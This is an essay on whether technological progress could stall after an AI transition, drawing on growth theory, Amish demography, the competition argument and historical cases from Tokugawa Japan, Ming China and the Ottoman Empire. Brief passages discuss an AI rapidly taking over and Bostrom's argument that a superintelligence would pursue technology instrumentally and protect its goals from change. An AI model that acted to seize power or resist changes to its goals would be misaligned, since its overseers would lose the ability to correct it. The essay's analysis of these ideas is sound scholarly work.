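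In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that MacAskill's case depends on a single AI rapidly taking over, which he thinks unlikely, and that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This answers the claim that lock-in could last for ever, but a billion years without progress would still be stagnation by almost any definition. Hanson also objects to MacAskill's wish for a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. MacAskill wants this to prevent humanity from settling on bad values by accident, but whoever held such a power could decide to extend the halt.

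### Communities that keep the world out

Lock-in might also happen one religious community at a time. In a 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a scenario in which the transition has gone fairly well. AI systems do what people want, power remains spread out, and everyone has an income. Governments allow closed communities but don't help people close them completely.

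Shlegeris expects the outside world to become frightening. Machines would design entertainment to capture each person's attention, and swindlers could afford to have an AI study every potential victim, so parents would have good reason to shield their children. Doing so is exhausting today because parents must check every book and friend, and the children may grow up without the qualifications they need to earn a living. AI could write thousands of gripping novels that agreed with the parents' beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child received. The lack of qualifications wouldn't matter if people no longer needed jobs. And if people stopped dying of old age, the elders who had set the rules would still be there to enforce them.

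He imagines a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The pastor learns that members will gradually lose their religion unless they use the technology to defend it, and receives a detailed plan for doing so. Some members follow the plan, and in the year 3000 their community still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

Many of Shlegeris's friends think people would not choose this if they thought about it carefully, because they would want their beliefs to fit the evidence. He replies that most people care more about the beliefs central to their identity than about any principle for revising beliefs, and that if an AI told them their faith was mistaken, they would look for another AI.

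Shlegeris may be right about this, but the communities he describes would be keen users of technology. They could accept new medicines and better tutors and still keep their beliefs fixed. They could slow progress elsewhere only with political power, and he thinks they might get it. If people could create as many descendants as they liked, and every descendant could vote, whoever created the most would win every election. A society might prevent this by restricting the vote to people who were alive at the singularity, but sheltered believers would then be a permanent voting bloc. Their one good reason to oppose other people's research would be that it might produce a form of persuasion their filters could not stop.

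### Why fewer people could mean fewer ideas

Hanson used to mock science fiction in which technology stands still for centuries and groups that resist innovation do well. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he concedes that he now expects a similar future. He thinks the world's population and economy will begin falling in about forty years, and innovation will nearly stop for several centuries. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, would eventually make the population grow again. Refusing new technology normally puts these groups at a disadvantage, but during a long pause there would be little new technology to refuse.

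The theory of economic growth links fewer people to fewer ideas. In the standard models, people produce ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. More people therefore means more researchers, more ideas and higher living standards for all. If each researcher has a fixed number of ideas a year and the number of researchers halves every 60 years, the yearly supply of ideas shrinks towards zero. The total that will ever arrive is then finite, about 87 years' worth at the starting rate (60/ln 2). Jones calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population dwindles. In his model, even a society that wants to encourage births can get stuck there if it delays too long.

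In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation remains. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has been doubling every D years and will switch to halving every H years. The output of the shrinking economy, added up over all future time, is H/ln 2 times its starting rate. The growing economy would produce D(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal gives

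T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would bring as much innovation as the entire decline. With D = 23.9 and H = 60, which corresponds to about 1.5 children per woman, T is 43 years. Hanson adds 30 years of growth before the switch and gets 73 years' worth of innovation. The total is 58 years if H is 30 and 92 years if H is 120.

The date of the switch matters about as much as the speed of the decline. The economist Dean Spears said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that United Nations demographers expect the world's population to peak in 2084. If the economy began to shrink then, the same formula with H = 60 would give about 101 years' worth of innovation from 2026.

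In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that inventiveness depends on how much activity there is now compared with everything that came before. This is his answer to the objection that the world of 1850 was very inventive with far fewer people than today's. An economy that has always doubled every 20 years does as much in its latest 20 years as in all its earlier history. A shrinking economy adds a smaller and smaller fraction to what people have already tried.

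A better objection is that very few people are researchers, perhaps one in a thousand. If that share rose tenfold, there would be as many researchers as now even after the population fell by 90%, which would take about 200 years at Hanson's middle rate. It might be hard for a smaller economy to support so many. Hanson also doubts that governments can do much, because they have long tried to promote innovation without much success. But they have never tried it with their survival at stake.

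Hanson also worries that the habit of innovating would be lost. In a passage quoted in *Declining fertility rates* (2023), he suggests that because people naturally resist change, "it might be hard to restart a culture of innovation" long after losing it. In the interview he compares innovators to a fishing community after the fish have gone. Fishing skills would be valuable again if the fish returned, but for centuries nobody would have a reason to practise them or teach them to their children.

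### How soon the Amish could inherit the world

The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who travel by horse and buggy. Hanson puts their number at 400,000 and says it doubles every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach 8 billion, a 20,000-fold increase, after about 14.3 doublings, or 286 years.

The Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, gives a slightly higher figure in its *Amish Population Profile 2026*, which estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026. Growing from there to the same total would take 14.2 doublings, or 284 years at the centre's doubling time of about 20 years. *How Do I Count Thee?*, a scholarly check on that doubling time, found that Amish settlements, households, church districts and ordained men mostly had doubling times within a few years of it.

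Recent growth has been slower. The Young Center's estimates for earlier years, including one for 2000 that appears in Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000*, imply the following:

| Period | Amish population | Implied doubling time | Years from 421,200 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2025 | 177,910 to 410,955 | 20.7 years | 294 |
| 2017–2026 | 318,390 to 421,200 | 22.3 years | 317 |
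| 2025–2026 | 410,955 to 421,200 | 28 years | 400 |

One year's growth is weak evidence, since the totals are estimates, but a small change in the growth rate adds a century to the forecast. But the Amish could become a majority with fewer than 8 billion people if the rest of the world's population shrank. If everyone else peaked at 10 billion in 2084 and then halved every 60 years, the Amish would equal them in number in about 2259 with a doubling time of 20 years, when each group would have about 1.3 billion people, or in about 2323 with a doubling time of 28 years.

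Hanson cites early Christianity as a precedent, saying that it doubled in size every 20 years for three centuries and then discarded much of Roman culture. But many early Christians were converts, whereas almost all Amish growth comes from births, so the Amish cannot grow faster by persuading their neighbours.

### How Amish communities choose technologies

The Amish have no central authority that approves or bans inventions. As Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt explain in *The Amish* (2013), each local congregation has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the Ordnung, which members reaffirm before communion, usually twice a year. When a new device appears, somebody often tries it while the others watch how it affects family and church life. The congregation may then accept it, forbid it or allow it with conditions. According to the Young Center, there are now 3,285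 congregations of 20 to 40 households.

They reach different and sometimes surprising decisions. Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver. Many refuse electricity from the public grid but accept batteries, solar panels or tools that run on compressed air. Churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, barred telephones from homes in the early twentieth century, and later let neighbours share one in an outdoor booth. Hanson explains the car rule as a way to limit contact with outsiders, since people cannot travel far by buggy. The telephone rules fit this explanation too, because a shared booth is useful for calling a doctor but inconvenient for a long chat.

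So the Amish don't oppose progress itself, and an Amish majority would probably neglect research rather than outlaw it. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 1972, and few of them could become scientists without leaving the community. Technology might then stagnate without any backlash.

### People who leave, and land that runs out

The forecast assumes that a group can grow 20,000-fold and stay much the same. The Young Center estimates that Amish families have five or more children on average and that at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. With five children and 85 per cent retention, each couple contributes 4.25 people to the next generation. Ignoring early deaths and people who never marry, growth would stop only if retention fell to 40 per cent. Departures at today's rate therefore would not stop growth,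 and the growth figures already include them.

People who leave the Amish could still matter a great deal to the future of science. An Amish population of a billion that lost up to 15 per cent of its children would supply well over a hundred million outsiders in each generation. Hanson's interviewer, Ivan Vendrov, pointed out that European cities once had more deaths than births, yet lasted for centuries because people kept arriving from the countryside. Hanson replied that cities could attract newcomers only because a large civilisation already existed there. He said that people who left the Amish after civilisation collapsed would have no such place to go, and might form a slightly less strict farming community. This is plausible for the first few leavers, but less so for a hundred million with libraries full of old science.

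Land is a more serious limit. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, which would give 8 billion people a fifth of a hectare each, far too little for every family to run a farm with horses. The Amish have already begun to adapt: they founded 43 new settlements in the past year, some for cheap farmland and others for specialised work off the farm, and in the largest settlements most men no longer farm. A much larger Amish population would have to live in towns and provide its own steel, medicines and defence, which the rest of society now supplies. Some congregations would probably accept more technology for these purposes and become richer than those that refused. Hanson expects the successors to build large-scale trade, grow rich and run into the same trouble as the present civilisation, so he forecasts a very long pause rather than a permanent end.

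The high Amish birth rate might not last through such changes. In *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, the blogger Kevin Drum attributes it to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If he is right, the Amish would have fewer children in an urban economy that needed educated women.

### Research that needs no births

Hanson allows for an exception that means his forecast would largely not apply after a singularity. If human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the economy has fallen too far, machines will replace the missing people and innovation will continue. He called this an "off chance" and thought the deadline would be hard to meet. That chance looks much less remote now that machines have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

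The growth-theory step also reverses once machines can produce ideas. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy contrasts the prospect of automated invention with two trends that would slow growth: discoveries are getting harder, and population is growing more slowly. A population that halves every 60 years loses a little over 1 per cent of its researchers each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If machines can substitute for researchers, a decline of 1 per cent a year in the number of human researchers would have little effect on growth.

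More automation does not necessarily mean faster progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research as combining existing ideas, which may be closely or distantly related. AI makes combining them easier, which draws in more research firms, but the competition leads firms to choose ideas that are closer together. In the model's simulations, automation beyond a certain level slows the growth of knowledge. This qualifies Hanson's exception but does not refute it, because the result depends on the functions used in the simulation and knowledge still grows, though more slowly.

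Hanson has a different doubt. He thinks AI systems would learn their values from human culture, and that their culture could then go wrong in the same way as ours. He blames low birth rates on the merging of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few large ones, which now change quickly and rarely suffer for their mistakes. If developers required all AI systems to share the values of a declining civilisation, he argues, the machines would decline with it. But a shortage of machines is easy to fix, so their decline would have to be a loss of interest in research.

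Even if machines did the research, the most fertile groups could become a majority of the human voters. Israel is an early example of what they might do. Ultra-Orthodox Jews are about one-seventh of its population, and their parties have often held the balance of power. They have used it mainly to win money for religious schools and exemptions from military service. Their rabbis restrict smartphones among their own followers but have left the country's technology companies alone. But they have also fought to keep buses off the roads on the Sabbath, so they are willing to impose rules on other people when they think religious law requires it.

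## The view that progress would continue whatever people felt

Even if most people don't care about research, they may still leave it alone, and progress would then depend only on the people and machines that pursue it. On this view, some always will. A government that fears its neighbours will pay for research its citizens find dull or repellent, and an AI system may improve its tools because better tools help with whatever else it is doing.

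### Rivals who do not abstain

Suppose one of two equally strong neighbouring countries gives up new technology. The other grows richer and can eventually outproduce or conquer it. The first country must then adopt the technology or rely on its neighbour's goodwill. Technology advances either way, even if most people in both countries would have preferred a quieter life.

Mokyr, who explained resistance to innovation as self-defence, thought this kind of rivalry was why resistance so often failed in Europe. In *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay for the magazine Reason, he argued that large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state could not stay inventive in the long run. No ruler ever united Western Europe, and competition among its states prevented stagnation there. He added that a king who gave in to opponents of an invention risked losing both the invention and its inventor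 to a rival. He also cited the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation stays at the forefront of invention for long. Progress continued because another nation took over each time.

Ideas benefited in the same way. Mokyr argues in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth* that Europe's political divisions made it hard for defenders of orthodoxy to suppress innovators. Descartes, for example, was French but did most of his work in the Dutch Republic.

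Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since India also spent much of its history divided among competing states and did not industrialise first. Rivalry also encourages spending mainly on what wins wars and markets. A government afraid of its neighbour has a strong reason to fund better drones but hardly any reason to fund the study of distant galaxies.

### A hundred groups and one defector

The argument gains much of its force from large numbers. Suppose that the world consists of 100 groups, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining from further invention for a century. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them abstain is

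0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If 100 groups each independently had a 99 per cent chance of abstaining from research for a century, the chance that all of them would abstain for five centuries would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. At least one group would more likely than not resume research within 69 years. More reliable groups would only delay this. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of abstaining for a century, the chance that all of them would abstain would be about 61 per cent over five centuries, but about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand years.

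These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the decisions are independent. If one world authority decided for everyone, and had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the ban in each century, the ban would probably last for several thousand years.

A shared culture could be even more effective. Suppose there is an even chance that the culture of all 100 groups makes research unthinkable, so none of them ever resumes it. Otherwise, each group independently has a 98 per cent chance of abstaining for a century. Any one group's overall chance of abstaining for the first century is still 99 per cent, but the groups are now more likely to abstain together.

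| Who decides | One century | Five centuries | Ten thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent groups | 37% | 0.7% | effectively 0% |
| 100 groups with a shared culture | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| One world authority | 99% | 95% | 37% |

MacAskill makes a related point in a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Some cultures spread more than others because they attract immigrants, have more children or cope better with new environments. If the whole world came to share one set of values, there would be much less pressure on those values to change. A halt to technological progress would therefore be much easier to maintain once values were locked in than before.

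The example also assumes that one group can restart progress alone and that the other 99 will let it. That is doubtful for AI at present. The essay *On Inevitability* (August 2026) points out that advancing the best AI systems costs hundreds of billions of dollars, that the same few researchers keep moving between the same companies, and that only the United States and China are competing. Two governments could stop such a technology more easily than a hundred could.

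But this concentration may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI chips are spreading to smaller countries, that researchers keep publishing ways to train a model efficiently on scattered computers, and that companies are trying to automate AI research. After the transition, a small town might have as much research capacity as a large country has now, and there could be far more than 100 groups to worry about.

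### Better tools for almost any purpose

AI systems might keep technology advancing even if no person wanted them to. Bostrom argues that better technology lets an agent turn resources more efficiently into whatever it values. A machine whose goal is to cure diseases, make paper clips or calculate digits of π can do more of it with faster computers and cheaper energy, so it has a reason to invent them even though invention is not its goal. Bostrom therefore calls technological perfection an instrumental goal. He especially expects a superintelligent system with no serious rivals to pursue it, since such a system could use new technology to reshape the world to suit its goals.

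Bostrom argues that such a machine might not stop once it had met its goals, because it can rarely be certain that it has. If its goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips, it can make them, count them, and then build better instruments to count them again. It would continue forever only if checking used up nothing it valued. A designer could remove the reason to continue by giving the machine a budget or a mild preference for leaving resources alone.

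Bostrom acknowledges other exceptions. A machine might have no use for a technology, or find that it takes too many resources. It might have made a binding promise not to develop it, or fear that rebels would use it. Its final goals might also rule out some kinds of research, and designers who wanted to limit progress would aim for such goals. The limit could last, because Bostrom also expects most agents to protect their final goals from change. He reasons that an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He allows that an agent might alter its goals to win the trust of partners, but the philosopher John Danaher, in a discussion for IEET, finds this odd and adds that Bostrom's wider warnings about AI would be somewhat weaker if machines changed their goals so easily.

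Instrumental reasons also favour some kinds of knowledge over others. In standard decision theory, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. A machine with purely practical goals would study superconductors but might never investigate how the Moon formed. At technological maturity, it might give up most research. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

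### A few curious people

Even a small number of people who care about questions like how the Moon formed could keep working on them. If one person in a million cared enough, a world of 8 billion would have 8,000 such people. If Dickerson was right that natural selection favoured curiosity, each generation will produce some more. History gives this idea some support. In *Bottom-up or top-down*, Mokyr accepts that ordinary people could sometimes overthrow a government, but thinks new technology and ideas came from a much smaller group.

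Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity by growing peas, and published them in 1866. Hardly anyone saw their importance until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results. His contemporaries' indifference did not prevent the discovery, but it delayed genetics by more than thirty years. Enthusiasts after a singularity would also need tools and permission to use them. Machines could supply the tools, but if the authorities banned research, the most curious people would be the easiest to identify.

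### Whether the future is already written

Some people conclude that nobody has any real choice about whether technological progress continues. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

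Their evidence is that different inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Isolated civilisations also resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over ten thousand years.

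The inventors' stories suggest that few of them were indispensable. But Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray all lived in countries that granted patents and had eager buyers, so their success is weak evidence about what would happen in a world that did not want inventions. The Aztecs had no iron, though people in the Middle East had been smelting it for more than 2,500 years. So even if progress is inevitable, it could stagnate for a very long time.

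In *Technocalvinism*, Drago adds that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal.

Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict some technologies. They think the United States could do without most nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. But they claim that people cannot forgo a technology that quickly brings an overwhelming economic or military advantage. Drago objects that one can always say afterwards that a technology people gave up must not have been decisive. Testing the claim would require choosing the decisive technologies in advance.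 Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons, and the result is mixed. Most states that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, though some could rely on American protection, and the weapons still exist.

Drago also says that people who believed their cause was inevitable would have no need to recruit for it. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues think that full automation will do great good and that people can still choose to have it sooner. Their reason for hurrying is the benefit they expect. Inevitability adds nothing to that reason, just as nobody, as *On Inevitability* points out, takes the certainty of death as a reason to die today.

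### How AI came to look inevitable

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief back at least to the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but that successive technologies together produce endless exponential growth. He traced this growth back to the Big Bang and called the singularity humanity's destiny. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids such cosmic language, but Fisher and Severini think he still treats technology as if it had a fate of its own.

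Sceptics have also misjudged growth curves. Theodore Modis, who thinks nearly all growth levels off, once estimated that internet use would stabilise at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it passed 90 per cent. Some of the doubts about AI that Fisher and Severini report now look wrong too, such as the suggestion that machines trained on human work could only reproduce it.

Their most useful argument, which does not depend on those doubts, is that if powerful companies and states believe human-level AI is coming whatever they do, each has a reason to get there first, and the resulting race may itself bring it about. This complicates the competition argument. A country that races only because it expects its rivals to race would stop if they credibly stopped, but one that wants to dominate the others would see their restraint as an opportunity. Correcting mistaken beliefs about inevitability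 could therefore end a race between countries of the first kind but would do little about the second.

The belief has reached legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six United States Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think a pause on AI was going to happen. Leach argues that senators took such ideas from the industry, but Senator Cory Booker had used the genie metaphor two hearings before Dally did. Leach is more convincing in pointing out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by calling AI unstoppable while warning that strict regulation could hold it back.

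*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar habit in essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI writes that after thousands of years of discovery, people learned to "melt sand" into computer chips and ended up with AI. This account leaves out the people who decided to pay for that work.

### Technologies that people left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, looked for cases in which people had held back a technology. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for Verfassungsblog, describes several dozen. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas also includes the Tokugawa shogunate's long restriction of firearms.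 He has collected about 160 possible cases in all, though he says that many need much more analysis.

In other cases nobody made a deliberate choice. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. These delays count against Barnett and colleagues' view that inventions appear soon after they become possible.

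Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get little attention, and because it is easy to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Sometimes that assumption is correct, and a government that drops a useless weapon has not shown much restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range.

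A determinist might dismiss the older cases by arguing that the societies involved were not truly technological. Maas replies in *No True Scotland* that nobody has a good test for this. If a society needs certain inventions to count as a civilisation, every civilisation will have them by definition. Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi, became the centre of a complex society that had no writing. But Maas grants that competition between societies can matter a great deal.

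His examples undermine the claim that every powerful technology will arrive on schedule. They are much weaker evidence that progress as a whole could stop, because the countries that abandoned one technology usually pressed on with others. The United States, for example, gave up death dust but built thousands of hydrogen bombs. Maas also thought AI would be harder to restrain than many earlier technologies, which had a single owner, faced public aversion, or needed years of costly work before they could earn anything. Public aversion to AI has grown since he wrote, but AI has also become far more profitable.

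### Complaints about the future

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future, which AI would only bring sooner. AI feels alien, but people's surroundings have long been drifting away from those humans evolved in. Machines may push wages down to subsistence, but Hanson expects that to happen eventually anyway, once people find faster ways to increase the population. Machines may also overpower humans and reject their values. He replies that descendants have always grown more capable than their ancestors and adopted different values, often against their ancestors' wishes.

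If Hanson is right, a ban on AI would only delay most of what the ban's supporters dislike, and preventing those things would require stopping change in general. He also observes that people have usually made great sacrifices for their descendants even so, which suggests that progress can continue despite much disapproval.

But speed may be much of what people object to. Families could adjust if wages fell over three centuries, but a fall over ten years would ruin people in the middle of their careers, and Hanson himself recommends insurance against that. The comparison with descendants is also strained, because children depend on their parents for years and usually grow up caring about them, which is a large part of why parents accept being overtaken.

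### What a halt would have to cover

Stopping even one technology can require control over many fields. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research as well as computing power, because better algorithms could make a dangerous system possible with far fewer chips. The treaty would forbid research into making chips that inspectors could not track. It could also restrict brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A treaty against progress in general would have to cover every field and every machine capable of research.

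Governments have failed to agree on much less than a halt to technological progress. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from this. One is that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it preserves one country's lead. Another is that a new technology can briefly make politicians consider proposals they would normally dismiss. The shock of a singularity might have the same effect, but a halt agreed then would have to last long after the shock wore off.

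Machines could also make a halt more likely by removing the independence between countries that the competition argument assumes. If a hundred countries used copies of the same two or three AI models for nearly all their research, a refusal that developers had built into those models, or a flaw that the models shared, could stop research in all of them at once, without any treaty. A country that wanted to continue would have to train its own model or put people back to work in its laboratories, and after a few generations it might have nobody who knew how to do either.

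## Whether states have chosen to give up technology and kept to it

Most of the technologies on Maas's list were single weapons or projects. Writers who think a whole society can choose to give up technological progress usually cite three older cases. Tokugawa Japan supposedly gave up guns, Ming China gave up ocean-going fleets, and the Ottoman sultans supposedly banned the printing press. All three were large, well-organised states, and they are usually said to have kept to their decisions for centuries. The decline of scientific writing in the medieval Islamic world may be closer to a society losing interest in science as a whole, though it isn't linked to any famous decree.

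### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Firearms reached Japan by the 1540s, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that the country's new rulers then disarmed the peasants and restricted gunmaking, and that the samurai, or warrior class, went back to the sword, which they thought more honourable. In his account, the Japanese hardly used guns for more than two hundred years after a rebellion that began in 1637. Perrin concluded that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, replied that the episode did not prove this.

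Specialists objected to the story itself. Conrad Totman, an American historian of Tokugawa Japan, reviewed the book critically in 1980, and Japanese historians have since shown from village and domain records that people kept their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying the country, ordered peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and guns. But the order's second article mentions only swords, and Hideyoshi's main aim was to make samurai visibly different from everyone else. His government let peasants keep guns for hunting.

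Gun counts suggest that Japan had not given up guns. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai had 200. In 1745 the 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns. After the rebellion of 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, and his successor returned them in 1639. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns for the whole country, or roughly one for every 150 to 200 people. It also reports the historian David Howell's view that villagers came to see guns as farm equipment, which they used against boar and deer.

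The Japanese kept guns but largely gave up shooting at each other. Under a law of 1610, if a village used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water, everyone in it could be put to death. Lords rarely fired on peasants, because they feared losing their legitimacy, and peasants who rose against their lords usually fired guns only as signals. Villages also supervised their own guns. One village refused to renew a man's permission to keep a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. This illustrates Bostrom's distinction between having a capability and using it.

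Perrin was right that Japan's military technology stopped advancing. In 1850 most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which the shooter fires with a burning cord, while European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, attributes this to peace, which reduced the demand for weapons, and to harsh restrictions on unauthorised gunmaking by the shogunate, the Tokugawa family's military government. The shogunate chose those restrictions to protect its own power, but it didn't need to decide that guns should stop improving, because peace left few people with a reason to pay for better ones.

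In the 1630s the shogunate deliberately cut Japan off, forbidding Japanese people to travel abroad, expelling the Portuguese and banning lords from building large ships. It feared Christianity and lords who might grow rich and well armed through foreign trade. Yet people kept improving techniques that were useful in peacetime. Totman's *The Green Archipelago* (1989) describes how the Japanese, having stripped much of their woodland, learned to grow timber on plantations. In 1720 the shogunate made it easier to import books on Western science. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, about four decades before American surgeons first used ether. Kojève, who thought the Japanese upper classes had lived without history, overlooked these improvements.

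The peaceful use of guns began to decline in the 1840s, before foreign powers put pressure on Japan, as masterless samurai and other armed wanderers alarmed the countryside and villagers came to regard guns as weapons again. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports, and the shogunate lifted its ban on large ships the same year. Domains were soon buying foreign rifles, and in 1868 the shogunate fell. Japan's strict modern gun laws date from the Allied occupation, which ordered civilians to surrender their weapons in 1945, rather than from the Tokugawa period.

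### The Ming fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried more than 27,000 men. Then the court ended the voyages, and China never sent out such a fleet again. Jared Diamond made the episode famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) as an example of the effects of political unity. A struggle between two factions at court stopped the fleets throughout China, whereas Columbus could take his plan from one European ruler to another until one paid for it. On the competition argument, China could keep to its decision because it had a single authority and no rival close enough to make it reconsider.

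The popular version of the Ming voyages treats several decisions, made by different people for different reasons, as one. Edward Dreyer argued in *Zheng He* (2007) that the Yongle emperor, who began the voyages, wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge China's supremacy and pay tribute, so the fleets were meant more to display power than to explore. Yongle was also fighting the Mongols, occupying Vietnam and building a new capital at Beijing, and his officials complained about the expense. His son suspended the voyages on taking the throne in 1424, and his grandson sent out only one more.

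Court politics also favored ending the voyages. Zheng He was a eunuch of the imperial household, and household eunuchs competed for influence with the scholar-officials who ran the ministries. Ending the voyages saved money and weakened the eunuchs. According to a later story, an official named Liu Daxia hid or burned Zheng He's records in the 1470s so that a eunuch could not use them to plan another expedition. Historians disagree about whether this happened. Even in the story, Liu complains that the voyages had wasted money and lives, and he doesn't object to ships themselves. By then, defending the northern frontier was a much more urgent expense, since the Mongols had captured an emperor in 1449.

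Limits on private shipping began before the voyages. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, when pirates and defeated rivals were active along the coast. Around 1500 the government threatened to execute people who built large ships with two or more masts without permission and used them to carry forbidden goods abroad. The state itself had come to need fewer seagoing ships because engineers had reopened the Grand Canal by 1415. Grain for the north could now travel inland, safe from storms and pirates, and government shipyards turned to building canal barges.

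Ming China stopped its voyages without turning against technology. Its armies copied Portuguese cannon within a few years of encountering them in the 1520s, and its farmers took up maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas. In 1637 Song Yingxing published an illustrated encyclopedia of techniques ranging from papermaking to metal casting. The decision to stop the voyages resembles the American decision to stop landing people on the Moon in 1972. Few would say Americans had turned against rockets, even though they did not return to the surface for more than fifty years.

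The ban on private trade worked badly. Coastal families smuggled, often with help from local officials, and a stricter campaign in the 1540s drove many traders into piracy. In 1567, after two decades of raids, the government legalised private voyages from a port in Fujian, though no foreign power had forced it to. It gave way because too many of its subjects wanted to trade, and because it could tax them if they did so openly. Chinese merchants were soon sailing to Manila to exchange silk for American silver.

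### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by the 1450s, but the first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic script, didn't publish its first book until 1729, in Istanbul. The familiar explanation for the delay is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in that script in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death.

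Nobody has produced either of the decrees said to have banned printing. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story back through centuries of citations. According to the historian Blair (2023), in *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, the trail led to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable travel writer who gave no evidence. Schwartz could find only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 a sultan forbade anyone to stop European merchants from selling Arabic books in the empire. In 1727 another sultan authorised Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open a press. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that there was a ban, although he noted that people commonly believed in one.

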